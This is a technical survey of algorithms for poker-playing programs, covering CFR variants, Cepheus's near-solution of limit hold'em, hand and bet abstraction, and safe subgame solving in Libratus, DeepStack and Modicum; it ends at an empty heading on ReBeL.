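In 2014, Oskari Tammelin proposed **CFR+**, a version of CFR that resets every negative regret total to zero. Suppose an action has a total of −100 and then starts to beat the current strategy by 3 per iteration. Ordinary CFR will not use it for 34 iterations, while CFR+ uses it after one. CFR+ also goes through the whole tree on each iteration instead of sampling.

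Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015) proved in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* that CFR+ is sound, but the proof does not explain why CFR+ is so much faster in practice. They also proved a bound on its regret compared with a strategy that may change over time, which they described as only a hint towards an explanation.

**Discounted CFR.** Results from early iterations can be misleading, as when betting the queen looked good because the opponent was folding kings. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's 2019 version gives these results less weight as the run goes on. It also shrinks positive and negative regret totals at different rates.

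**Predictive CFR+**, which Gabriele Farina and colleagues published in 2021, acts on a guess about the next iteration's regrets, usually that they will be the same as the last ones. In the earlier example, the last regrets were 0, −1 and 3, and the totals were 0, 2 and 4 after the negative total was reset to zero. Adding the guess makes the totals 0, 1 and 7, so the program raises seven times in eight instead of two times in three. This saves an iteration when the guess is good, and the next update corrects any error.

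**Deep CFR.** All the versions above keep a table with an entry for every information set. Deep CFR instead trains a neural network to estimate the regrets. The network applies what it learns in one situation to similar ones, so Deep CFR can handle larger games, but the estimates introduce errors. Fan and Farina (2026) argue in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that methods based on CFR still don't work well for games such as Stratego, which last much longer and involve far more hidden information than two cards. They instead use reinforcement learning, which adjusts their program's strategy directly from the results of self-play. The program has a positive win rate in heads-up no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, a strong program that researchers often use as an opponent.

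### Running CFR in parallel

The work within a CFR iteration is hard to divide among processors because values at the end of a hand depend on probabilities from the start, and the regrets depend on those values. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) splits each iteration into seven stages. The program first passes probabilities forward through the tree, then evaluates the ends of hands, then passes values back and updates the regrets. Within a stage, different processors can work on different information sets or different parts of the tree without changing the result.

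The method solves part of a game during a hand, when a program has only a few seconds. A neural network on a graphics processor estimates the values at points where the calculation stops before the end of the hand, while the ordinary processor evaluates showdowns. With all five shared cards on the table, each player can hold 1,081 different hands, so comparing every pair takes more than a million comparisons. Sorting the hands by strength reduces this to a single pass through the list, with a correction because both players cannot hold the same card.

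On a desktop machine with five processor threads and one graphics processor, an iteration took 47 to 54 milliseconds after the first betting round, on a tree with more than a billion possible histories. This was 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast as with a single thread. After the same running time, the strategy was about a seventh as exploitable as the one produced by the open-source solver PokerRL.

Also in 2026, Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as operations on large matrices, which graphics processors handle well. According to Li and Huang, this version is faster than the most basic form of CFR but much slower than the best programs running on a single ordinary processor, and it does not support the shortcuts programs use during play.

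### Cepheus

In January 2015, Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em with a program called Cepheus. The largest game anyone had previously solved with CFR was a simplified form of limit hold'em with 3.8 × 10¹⁰ information sets. The full game has more than 300 times as many.

Storage was the first obstacle, because keeping the regrets and the average strategy as four-byte numbers would have taken 262 terabytes. The team rounded the numbers to integers and arranged them to compress well, which reduced the regrets to a thirteenth of their size. The data still didn't fit in the computers' working memory, so each machine kept its share on disk and loaded one piece at a time. This added only about 5% to the running time.

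The computation ran on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each. The team divided the game into 110,565 parts, according to the betting in the first two rounds and the cards on the flop, and distributed them among 199 machines. The remaining machine handled the start of the game and collected the results. Each iteration of CFR+ took about an hour. The full run of 1,579 iterations lasted 68.5 days, equivalent to 900 years on a single core. It used 10.9 terabytes of disk space.

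Cepheus uses the current strategy, although the theorem about equilibrium applies to the average strategy. The team had noticed that with CFR+ the current strategy also tends towards zero exploitability. They calculated both in this run and discarded the average because it was more exploitable. No proof guaranteed that the current strategy would be good, but they did not need one because they could measure the finished strategy directly. A method from 2011 had made it practical to calculate the best response to a strategy in the full game. The best response to Cepheus wins 0.986 mbb/hand, just under a thousandth of a big blind per hand.

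Bowling and colleagues argue that nobody could tell such a strategy from a perfect one by playing against it. They imagine an opponent who knows the best response, never makes a mistake, and plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so luck alone still moves the average over a lifetime by

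```
5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70)  ≈  0.00064 big blinds  =  0.64 mbb/hand
```

in a typical case. To be 95% sure that an edge is real, the opponent needs an average at least 1.64 times that size, or 1.05 mbb/hand. The opponent's true edge is smaller than this. In more than one such lifetime in twenty, the perfect opponent would end up behind. The argument sets a reasonable standard for human players, though a computer can play far more than 61 million hands, and anyone with the strategy can calculate its flaws without playing at all.

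The solution also settled some old questions about the game. The dealer, who acts last in every round after the first, wins between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/hand when both sides play perfectly. Players had disagreed about whether the dealer should ever open by calling instead of raising, and Cepheus does so only 0.06% of the time. When it isn't the dealer, Cepheus folds fewer hands to a raise than most people do and re-raises more often with low pairs. Other equilibrium strategies may differ on these details.

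With Cepheus, researchers could test their older programs against a near-perfect opponent. Bowling and colleagues' 2017 version of the paper compares how many mbb/hand those programs lose to a best response and to Cepheus. Hyperborean was Alberta's entry in the annual competition, and CFR-BR was the closest program to equilibrium before Cepheus.

| Program | Loses to a best response | Loses to Cepheus |
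|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 ± 2.9 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

The 2009 program did better against Cepheus than the 2007 one, but its worst-case loss was much higher, at more than half of what a player loses by folding every hand. Competition results alone would have made the 2009 program look like an improvement.

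Cepheus also played visitors to its website and won 170 mbb/hand over about 3.6 million hands. Many of these visitors were probably weak players, and most did not finish one 100-hand match. To estimate how the stronger players did, the team took the 821 usernames with at least 500 hands, ranked them on half of their hands and measured their results on the other half, so that luck in the first half would not affect the result. The top fifth still lost 87 mbb/hand.

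### What "essentially solved" leaves open

Researchers use Victor Allis's definitions to distinguish several grades of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved when its value is known, and weakly solved when there is also a practical strategy that achieves this value from the start of the game. Bowling and colleagues call limit hold'em "essentially weakly solved" because their strategy comes very close to achieving the game's value. The exact value is still unknown, but it must lie within a range of 2 mbb/hand.

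A game is strongly solved when a known strategy achieves the right value from every legal position. This term has no clear meaning in poker, because a position has no single value unless the players' ranges (the probabilities of the hands each might hold) are specified. The guarantee for Cepheus applies to its average result over whole hands. Like any equilibrium player, Cepheus may not take full advantage of an opponent's mistakes.

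The method does not extend directly to no-limit hold'em. Cepheus needed a little under one byte of disk space per information set. At the same rate, the no-limit game with 200 big blinds per player would take about 10¹⁶⁰ bytes, even after merging deals that differ only in suit.

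## How is a game too large to solve made smaller?

Before programs could do much calculation during a hand, most handled the size of hold'em by solving a smaller version of it, called an abstraction. An abstraction treats similar hands as the same hand and allows only a few bet sizes. An algorithm such as CFR then found a near-equilibrium of the small game. During play, the program matched each real situation to one in the small game and played the solution's action for it. Ganzfried (2015), in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em*, calls this three-step procedure the leading approach among strong programs for large games. The procedure guarantees near-equilibrium play only in the small game.

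### Grouping hands

Deals that differ only in the names of the suits can share a strategy without any loss, because no suit outranks another. By Johanson's count, merging them reduces the number of combinations of private and shared cards that one player can see on the river from about 56 billion to 2.4 billion. This method can't reduce the number much further, because there are only 24 ways to rename four suits.

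Any larger reduction loses information. The usual method sorts hands into groups, called buckets, and uses one strategy for each bucket. The simplest measure is hand strength, the chance of winning at the showdown, averaged over all the cards still to come. But two hands with the same average can need different play.

Suppose one card is still to come, and the opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one. The player has one of these two hands:

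- A draw. Half of the possible river cards turn it into a hand that beats everything the opponent can hold. With the other half it loses to everything.
- A middling pair. It beats the opponent's weak hands and loses to the strong ones, whatever the last card is.

Both hands win half the time. The opponent now bets 30 chips into a pot of 40. A call makes the pot 100, and one more bet of 100 will be possible on the river. To keep the sums short, we assume the opponent knows which type of hand the player has, but not whether the draw came in.

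With the draw, the player becomes the bettor from the river game solved earlier and knows which hand is best, while the opponent has to guess. The opponent calls half the time, so a winning hand earns 150 chips on average and a bluff earns nothing. The draw is therefore worth 75 chips. With the pair, the roles are reversed, so the opponent wins 75 chips on average and the player gets the other 25.

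| Hand | Chance of winning | Value after calling | Cost of the call | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | 50% | 75 | 30 | +45 |
| Pair | 50% | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The player should call with the draw and fold the pair. A program that puts both hands in the same bucket has to play them the same way. If the two hands are equally common, calling gains 20 chips on average, so the program calls with both and loses 5 chips whenever it has the pair.

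Hands can be grouped by the average square of their final strength, which separates some hands that have the same average strength. A draw that is equally likely to end with a strength of 1 or 0 and a pair that always ends at 1/2 both have an average strength of 1/2, but the draw's average square is 1/2 and the pair's is 1/4. Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron, in *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets*, used this measure to sort hands into 64 buckets on the flop, then split each bucket into eight on the turn and again on the river.

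Later methods compare the whole distribution of future strengths, often by earth mover's distance. This measure treats each distribution as piles of earth along a line from 0 to 1. The distance is the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it moves. The pair has all its earth at 0.5 and the draw has half at each end, so all the earth must move by 0.5 and the distance is 0.5. A third hand that ends at 0.4 or 0.6 equally often is 0.1 away from the pair and 0.4 away from the draw, so it belongs with the pair. Comparing the piles position by position would not show this, since no two of these hands have a pile in the same place.

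### PsOpti

Billings, Burch and colleagues (2003) were the first to try this on a full-scale form of poker, in *Approximating Game-Theoretic Optimal Strategies for Full-scale Poker*. They reduced heads-up limit hold'em from about 10¹⁸ states to a set of models with about 10⁷ states each. They called the resulting programs PsOpti, for "pseudo-optimal", because nothing guaranteed that the solutions would be good in the real game. CFR did not exist yet, so they used linear programming, which took less than a day per model but needed up to two gigabytes of memory.

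The models allowed three bets per round instead of four, which hardly changed the solutions, though a limit of two changed them radically. In each round, the models sorted each player's hands into six or seven buckets. One bucket held only weak hands with a good chance of improving, and most of the bluffs in the solutions came from it. The models replaced the cards with the probabilities of moving from one pair of buckets to another when a new card was dealt.

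Four betting rounds were still too many for one model, so the team split the game after the first round. PsOpti1 combined Alex Selby's existing solution for the first round with four models of the later rounds, each for a different pot size. These models assumed that all hands were equally likely on the flop, regardless of the earlier betting. PsOpti2 instead estimated the players' ranges from a separate model of the first three rounds, which should have been better. But PsOpti1 beat it by 90 mbb/hand, and the team later found programming errors in PsOpti2 and signs that its buckets were badly chosen.

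PsOpti1 won 57 mbb/hand from human volunteers over about 46,000 hands. Gautam Rao, one of the most successful online players of the time, beat it by 48 mbb/hand over 7,030 hands. That result is weak evidence that Rao was the better player, because Billings and colleagues report a typical spread of about six big blinds per hand, which means luck alone typically moves the average over that many hands by about 72 mbb/hand. Rao did badly at first with an aggressive style because the program would call all the way to the showdown with as little as a jack-high hand. Billings and colleagues thought that an expert who understood the program's design could eventually beat it by 200 mbb/hand or more.

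### Bets that the small game lacks

In no-limit hold'em, an abstraction also has to leave out most bets. Schnizlein and colleagues' program could only fold, call, bet the size of the pot or bet all its chips. CFR found a strategy for this small game within 24 hours, and the strategy beat every entrant in the 2007 no-limit competition when the team replayed the event.

An opponent can still bet any amount, so the program has to treat each bet as one of the sizes in the smaller game. The common rule at the time chose the closest size by ratio. With 100 chips in the pot and 900 left to bet, the border between a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet is √(100 × 900) = 300, so the program responds to a bet of 290 as if it were 100.

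In the river game, the pot is again 100 chips and the bettor has the winning hand 40% of the time. The program treats bets of 50 and 150 as pot-sized bets and calls half of them. The bettor can exploit this by betting 150 with every winning hand and 50 with every losing one.

| | Every bet is 100 | 150 with winning hands, 50 with losing hands |
|---|---|---|
| Average from a winning hand | 150 | 175 |
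| Average from a bluff | 0 | 25 |
| Bettor's overall average | 60 | 85 |

The bettor only needs to know that the program treats the two bets as the same. Schnizlein and colleagues developed a way to detect this with high accuracy in under 100 hands.

They also built an opponent that never looks at its cards. It calls before the flop and folds if the program bets on the flop. Otherwise it makes the largest bet that the program treats as pot-sized, and then, on the turn, the smallest bet that the program treats as all-in. The program then acts as if the pot were much smaller than it is and folds too often. This opponent won $27 a hand with a $2 big blind, or about 13,500 mbb/hand, 18 times what a player loses by folding every hand.

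Soft translation chooses at random between the two nearest bet sizes in the small game, favouring the closer one. With this method and the same strategy for the small game, the program now won more than $5 a hand from the opponent that ignored its cards. A more careful opponent, which bet large with good hands and small with bad ones, still won $1.50 a hand from the program, down from $5.42.

Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, replaced such rules of thumb with a formula derived from the solutions of simple poker games. Let x be the bet and let A and B be the nearest smaller and larger sizes in the abstraction, all as fractions of the pot. The program treats the bet as A with probability

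```
f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))
```

For a bet of 150 chips between known sizes of 100 and 900, A is 1, B is 9 and x is 1.5, so f is 3/4. In the river game, equilibrium play calls a bet of 100 half the time and a bet of 900 a tenth of the time. The program therefore calls the 150-chip bet with probability 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/10 = 40%, which is the equilibrium frequency for that size. The formula gives the equilibrium frequency for every bet between two known sizes. It also makes the program call a 50-chip bluff two-thirds of the time, so the bluff earns nothing. The bettor's average falls from 85 to 64, which is what a 150-chip bet would earn against perfect play.

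The match is exact only when no betting follows. Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon program that lost to four professionals in 2015, used this formula and still had trouble later in the hand. It once folded an ace and a four after putting in almost half its chips. Calling would have been right if it could win about a quarter of the time, and it would have won a third of the time against its opponent's pair of nines. But it had translated a raise into a smaller one, so it looked up a strategy for a pot in which it had put 7,000 chips instead of nearly 10,000. In another hand, a raise fell just below the smallest size in the abstraction. The formula gave a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and Claudico happened to do so. Ganzfried argues that better formulas or better-chosen sizes would not remove the problem, since any abstraction small enough to solve leaves gaps between its bet sizes.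 Some Alberta programs tried to correct the mismatch in pot size by making bets they would not otherwise have made.

### When a finer abstraction plays worse

Designers generally assumed that a larger abstraction would produce a stronger program. Competition results supported them, since each year's winner had, roughly speaking, solved the largest abstraction. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the assumption in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*. They used Leduc hold'em, a game with a six-card deck of two jacks, two queens and two kings, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a bet per hand, with both players using the same abstraction.

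| What the abstraction includes | Exploitability in the full game |
|---|---|
| Limit game: jack and queen merged | 272.2 |
| Limit game: jack, queen and king all separate | 359.9 |
| No-limit game: only all-in bets | 238.0 |
| No-limit game: pot-sized and all-in bets | 373.3 |

In both games the finer abstraction gave the more exploitable strategy. A small game can have many equilibria, so the solver might have found a bad one. The team checked this for the limit game by calculating the least exploitable equilibrium of each abstraction. The finer abstraction's equilibrium was still more exploitable, at 357.7 against 272.2 for the coarser one.

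They explain the effect with a game in which the two players each choose once, at the same time. The numbers are the row player's winnings.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose an abstraction leaves the row player only B and the column player only c. The row player chooses B, which wins at least 5 even in the full game. If A is added to the abstraction, the solution switches to A, because A wins 8 against c and B wins 5. But A wins nothing if the real opponent chooses d. The extra option let the solver exploit a weakness that the opponent has only in the smaller game.

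Giving the opponent more options can also lead to a strategy that guarantees less. If the column player has only a and b, any strategy that chooses B at least 62.5% of the time is an equilibrium for the row player, and each guarantees at least 3.75 in the full game. Adding c leaves a single equilibrium, which chooses B about 55% of the time and guarantees only 3.27.

Waugh and colleagues proved that refining a player's abstraction never makes the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent keeps the full game. Training against an unrestricted opponent can make a large difference. A Leduc player that ignored its private card until the shared card appeared, but trained against an unrestricted opponent, had an exploitability of 219.3, compared with 348.9 for a player with full information that trained against an opponent unable to tell jacks from queens. Hold'em is usually too large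 to give even one side the full game.

### Newer ways to choose buckets and bets

Eric Jackson's 2013 program Slumbot plays a strategy that a distributed form of CFR computed in advance for an abstracted no-limit game. Li and colleagues call it the best open-source poker program before 2025, but it lost to GTOWizard by 194 mbb/hand over 150,000 hands. Schmid had already judged abstraction-based methods mostly obsolete in 2021, partly because testers had exploited even the best of them by huge margins. That judgment is fair for whole no-limit strategies prepared in advance, but programs that calculate during a hand have only seconds to do it, and recent research uses abstraction to make that calculation smaller.

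In some of this work, an algorithm chooses the bet sizes. Hawkin, Holte and Szafron adjusted the sizes separately for each bet and got an abstraction of no-limit hold'em about a third as large as a leading hand-made one. *RL-CFR* (Li, Fang and Huang, 2024) used reinforcement learning to pick the sizes. The resulting program beat Slumbot by 84 ± 17 mbb/hand and a copy of ReBeL, Brown and colleagues' 2020 search program, by 64 ± 11.

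*Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2025) combines abstraction with pruning, which leaves unpromising parts of the game out of the calculation. Both steps are guided by estimates of each hand's value. The program reached an approximate equilibrium in 1–2% of the solving time that a copy of DeepStack needed, and it beat both that copy and Slumbot. The value estimates came from neural networks that first had to be trained on billions of samples.

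A year later, the same researchers eliminated the need for the networks. In *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2026) run a few iterations of CFR on the unabstracted game, record each hand's value at every decision, and group hands with similar values. After ten iterations the strategy is still far from equilibrium, but the ranking of the hands is already almost final, with a rank correlation above 0.996.

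The method was tested on three games: ordinary river situations, a variant with two sets of shared cards, and an artificial game with random payoffs. The table gives exploitability with 200 buckets, as a percentage of the pot for the first two games and on the same numerical scale for the third.

| Game | Grouped by chance of winning | Grouped by value, 10 iterations | Grouped by value, 500 iterations |
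|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary river | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
| Two sets of shared cards | 0.181 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Random payoffs | 1.685 | 0.288 | 0.284 |

The gains are largest where a hand's chance of winning is a poor guide to how to play it. On an ordinary river, ten iterations did slightly worse than the old measure. Five hundred iterations reduced exploitability by 24%, but by the paper's formula they take more computation than solving the abstracted game afterwards. Fifty iterations reduce exploitability by 10% and add about 14% to the computation.

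Grouping hands by value instead of by chance of winning gives a limited improvement in ordinary poker, partly because some cards rule out hands for the opponent. Suppose the shared cards are the seven, nine and queen of hearts, the three of diamonds and the king of clubs. A player with the ace of hearts and the two of spades has a weak hand, but bluffing is more attractive because the opponent cannot have the highest flush. Grouping by chance of winning puts this hand with others that lack this advantage, but grouping by value can separate them.

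Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, object to sorting hands into buckets at all, because it permanently discards the small differences between hands in the same bucket. They instead describe each situation by a list of numbers, so that similar situations get similar but not identical lists.

Li and Huang's method works only if the unabstracted game fits in memory, so it cannot handle all of no-limit hold'em. They propose using it during play, on the part of the game that the current hand has reached.

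## How can a program plan during a hand when it cannot see the other cards?

Chess programs plan during the game by searching the next few moves and estimating the value of the positions they reach. Schmid traces this method back to 1950, when Alan Turing's chess algorithm looked two moves ahead, and notes that until recently it worked only in games without hidden information. A poker program cannot search from the current position alone, because the right play depends on parts of the game that the hand never reached. It also cannot stop after a few moves and give each position a fixed value, because the value depends on both players' ranges.

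### A coin game

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin game to show why the starting point is a problem. One player, the holder, flips a coin, and only the holder sees how it lands. The holder can then sell the coin or let the other player, the guesser, guess how it landed. The amounts below are the holder's winnings in dollars, and the guesser's winnings are the opposite.

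```
Holder sees the coin
├─ sell → heads: +0.50   tails: −0.50
└─ play → guesser names a side
     ├─ right → −1
     └─ wrong → +1
```

A guesser who always says heads loses 75 cents a round on average, because the holder sells when the coin lands heads and plays when it lands tails. Always saying tails loses 25 cents on average. The best strategy is to say heads one time in four. A holder with heads then gains an average of 50 cents by playing (3/4 − 1/4), and a holder with tails loses an average of 50 cents. Both figures match the sale prices, so the holder averages zero whether selling or playing. The guesser cannot do better, because the holder can always sell.

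If the sale prices are swapped, so that heads sells for −0.50 and tails for +0.50, the guesser should now say heads three times in four. The guessing part of the game has not changed, so a program that began its calculation there could not distinguish the two versions. The prices matter because they determine which coins the holder would rather keep. Similarly, what a poker player could have earned by checking or folding earlier affects which hands they bet.

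### Safe subgame solving

Many programs that calculate during play start with a blueprint, a rough strategy for the whole game that they compute in advance, usually by solving an abstraction. During a hand, they look for a better strategy for the subgame they have reached. In poker, a subgame is everything that can follow a particular sequence of bets and shared cards.

A program can try to improve its strategy during a hand by assuming that its opponent has followed the blueprint. Researchers call this method unsafe subgame solving, because it can make the strategy more exploitable. Suppose that in a poor blueprint for the coin game, the holder plays three quarters of the time with heads and half the time with tails. The guesser says heads half the time, says tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits, which pays the holder a dollar and is never a good choice. If the holder has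 followed this blueprint, the coin is heads 60% of the time when the holder plays, so the guesser should always say heads. But a holder who foresees this can sell heads, play with tails and average 75 cents, compared with at most 50 cents against the guesser's original strategy.

Safe methods avoid relying on a guess about the opponent's range. They need two things from the rest of the game:

- the program's own range, which follows from its own earlier strategy;
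- for each hand the opponent could hold, the most that the opponent could earn in this subgame against the blueprint.

The program then solves an enlarged subgame with an extra choice at the start. For each possible hand, the opponent may enter the original subgame or leave and collect the amount on the list. The program keeps its own strategy from the solution and discards the opponent's.

The extra choice protects the program because an opponent will enter with any hand that can earn more than its payment. The program can always hold every hand to its payment or less by playing the blueprint, so an equilibrium of the enlarged subgame gives no hand more than it could earn before.

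In the coin game, the payments are 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. A guesser who says heads between half and three quarters of the time meets both limits. The blueprint also meets them, so resolving, the simplest safe method, might return a strategy that still forfeits a quarter of the time. Maxmargin instead looks for the strategy that pushes the value of every hand as far below its payment as possible, which here means guessing heads five times in eight.

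Brown and Sandholm improved on this by taking the sale into account. A holder who plays with heads gives up a sale worth 50 cents for a branch worth nothing under the blueprint. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. The guesser can let heads earn up to 50 cents in the subgame without making playing more attractive than selling, and so can concentrate on tails. The program therefore raises the payment for heads to 50 cents.

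The best payments are the equilibrium values of the two sides of the coin, 0.50 and −0.50. Only the correct strategy meets both limits.

| Method | Payment with heads, tails | How often the guesser says heads | Holder's best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | – | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | none | always | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 0, 0.50 | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Maxmargin with the gift | 0.50, 0.50 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
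| Equilibrium values | 0.50, −0.50 | 1/4 | 0 |

A single decision by the opponent can lead to many subgames, depending on the next card, and the program solves each without solving the others. If it gave away the whole gift in every subgame, the total could make a bad decision profitable for the opponent. The strict version of the method prevents this by dividing the gift among them.

A real program has to estimate the equilibrium values, so it loses the guarantee that the result will be no worse than the blueprint. But values are easier to estimate than strategies. Brown and Sandholm solved a form of hold'em that ends after the flop betting, in which the player in the better seat wins about 37 mbb/hand with perfect play. An abstraction with 0.02% of the full game's size produced strategies that a perfect opponent could beat by 112 mbb/hand in one seat and 21 in the other, but its estimate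 of the better seat's winnings was 35 mbb/hand, close to the true value.

They measured exploitability in mbb/hand, using a version of this game with several bet sizes. The blueprints sorted flop hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Resolving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
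| Maxmargin | 134.7 | 77.9 | 19.5 |
| Estimated values with gifts and other refinements | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Unsafe solving did better than the strictly safe methods with the two coarser blueprints, and it did well in most of the other tests. With the finest blueprint, it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable. The method in the bottom row also gave up some of the theoretical protection, by using estimates and allowing larger gifts than the theory does, but it had the lowest exploitability in all three columns.

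### Libratus

Subgame solving also handles bets that the abstraction left out. If the blueprint contains a bet of $100 but the opponent bets $101, the program builds a subgame that starts after the $101 bet, solves it, and adds the solution to the blueprint. Repeating this after each unfamiliar bet is called nested subgame solving. The program no longer has to treat one bet as another, a practice that had caused Claudico a lot of trouble.

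Libratus, the program that Brown and Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon, combined three parts:

1. A detailed blueprint, computed in advance, which it looked up during the first two betting rounds.
2. Nested subgame solving from the turn onwards, with every calculation running to the end of the hand.
3. Overnight repairs. In the first two rounds, Libratus still usually rounded unfamiliar bets to nearby sizes. During its 2017 match against professionals, it spent the nights computing replies to sizes that they had actually used and the blueprint lacked, and added these to the blueprint.

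The repairs changed where Libratus was accurate, but the new replies were still approximations of equilibrium play, with no attempt to exploit particular players.

Libratus's blueprint took millions of core hours to compute and terabytes of memory to store, and the program also used a supercomputer during play. It needed such a detailed blueprint because a subgame that starts before the turn and runs to the end of the hand was too large to solve in time. To plan that early, a program has to stop its calculation at some point before the end of the hand.

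### DeepStack

DeepStack, which researchers in Alberta and Prague completed at about the same time, has no blueprint. Whenever it must act, it computes a strategy for the current subgame, uses it for one action and discards it. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving. Between decisions, DeepStack stores only its own range and a value for each hand the opponent could hold. These values are the payments in the enlarged subgame.

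1. At the start of a hand, all private hands are equally likely in DeepStack's range. The opponent's values are what each hand is worth before the betting.
2. To act, DeepStack solves the enlarged subgame and picks an action at random with the resulting probabilities.
3. After its own action, it updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's values with those it has just computed for that action.
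4. After new shared cards, it removes the hands that they rule out and takes the opponent's values for those cards from its last calculation.
5. After the opponent acts, it changes neither list.

The last rule works even though a bet is evidence about the opponent's cards, because the stored values are upper limits on what the opponent can earn with each hand, and choosing one bet instead of another doesn't raise them. The next calculation produces the opponent's range by working out, for each hand, whether the opponent would enter the subgame or take the payment. DeepStack therefore needs no translation rule for unusual bets.

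In practice, DeepStack speeds up the calculation for its first action in a round by using an estimate of the opponent's range. When the opponent has already acted, DeepStack mixes the estimate with random hands in a way that preserves the guarantee. When DeepStack acts first, it relies more on the estimate and could lose the guarantee if the estimate is wrong.

Before and on the flop, the calculation stops at the end of the betting round, and a neural network estimates what would happen afterwards. On the turn and river, DeepStack solves the rest of the hand, although its turn calculation groups river hands into buckets. The network's inputs are:

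- the size of the pot relative to the players' chips;
- the shared cards;
- both players' ranges, as probabilities over 1,000 buckets of similar hands.

DeepStack's network outputs a value, as a fraction of the pot, for every hand that each player could hold. A final step adjusts these values so that one player's expected gain equals the other's loss. DeepStack has to run the network again on every iteration of CFR because the players' ranges change, whereas a chess program can evaluate a position once and keep the result.

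Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on the resulting errors:

```
exploitability  <  k₁ε + k₂/√T
```

Here ε is a limit on the network's error, T is the number of CFR iterations, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. A better network and more iterations therefore bring play as close to equilibrium as desired. The proof does not cover DeepStack as it played, because the program considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. Limiting the actions reduces a subgame from as many as 10¹⁷ decision points to about 10⁷, which one graphics card can solve in less than five seconds. In its matches with professionals, DeepStack took an average of three seconds per action, and its opponents took about fifteen.

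Most of the computing went into the networks' training data. The team generated ten million random situations on the turn and solved each with 1,000 iterations of CFR+. This took more than 175 core years. They then used the turn network to solve one million random flop situations, which took half a year of processor time, spread over twenty graphics processors. They trained a third network, for the first betting round, on the flop network's average results over all 22,100 possible flops.

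The players' ranges in these situations were also random. A recursive procedure split the hands into a stronger and a weaker half, divided the probability between them at random, and repeated this within each half. CFR passes through many strange ranges before it reaches a solution, and the network has to give sensible values for those too.

Nobody can calculate DeepStack's exploitability exactly, but the team looked for weaknesses with a method called local best response, which uses the program's action probabilities to choose the most profitable reply, assuming no further bets will follow. Local best response won at least 3,300 mbb/hand from each of three abstraction-based programs, more than four times what a player loses by always folding. Against DeepStack it lost more than 350 mbb/hand. The test can miss flaws that take several well-planned bets to exploit, so the result does not show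 that DeepStack is close to equilibrium, only that it lacks the large, easily found weaknesses of the older programs.

### Letting the opponent choose how to continue

In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) point out that DeepStack's training took over a million core hours and that the program never beat earlier top programs. They use both points to argue for a method that needs less computation. It gives the opponent one more choice at the point where the calculation stops, instead of having a network learn values for every possible pair of ranges.

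In the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors, in which scissors doubles the stakes, a program that looked only one move ahead valued all three throws equally. Now let the opponent choose a reply after the throw, without seeing it. The stopping points then have these values for the first player:

| First player's throw | Opponent chooses rock | Opponent chooses paper | Opponent chooses scissors |
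|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +2 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Scissors | −2 | +2 | 0 |

If the first player always throws rock, the opponent chooses paper. Only the mix of 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors prevents the opponent from gaining, and the calculation can now find it.

In poker, each choice is a complete strategy for the rest of the hand. The opponent must make the same choice in situations they cannot tell apart, since otherwise the choice would depend on cards they haven't seen. Brown and colleagues proved that the method finds an equilibrium strategy if the opponent has enough choices. There are far too many possible strategies to list them all, but they found that ten or fewer choices worked well. One reason is that the opponent chooses separately at each information set where the calculation stops, so ten strategies and a hundred such information sets give 10¹⁰⁰ combinations.

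On the second betting round, the opponent has four strategies, which come from altering the blueprint, for example by multiplying the probability of folding by ten. On the first round, the program starts with a list containing only the blueprint and solves the early part of the game. It then computes a strategy that exploits the solution, adds it to the list and solves again, until the list has ten strategies.

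The resulting program, Modicum, ran on an ordinary four-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. It beat Slumbot by 11 mbb/hand (standard error 5) and Baby Tartanian8, the winner of the 2016 computer competition, by 6 (standard error 3). These margins are small, but Modicum used far less computing power than Libratus or DeepStack.

The method still needs a good blueprint, and each extra strategy requires more computation. But it extends to games with more than two players, as *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) points out, and Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, used it.

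### ReBeL and public belief states

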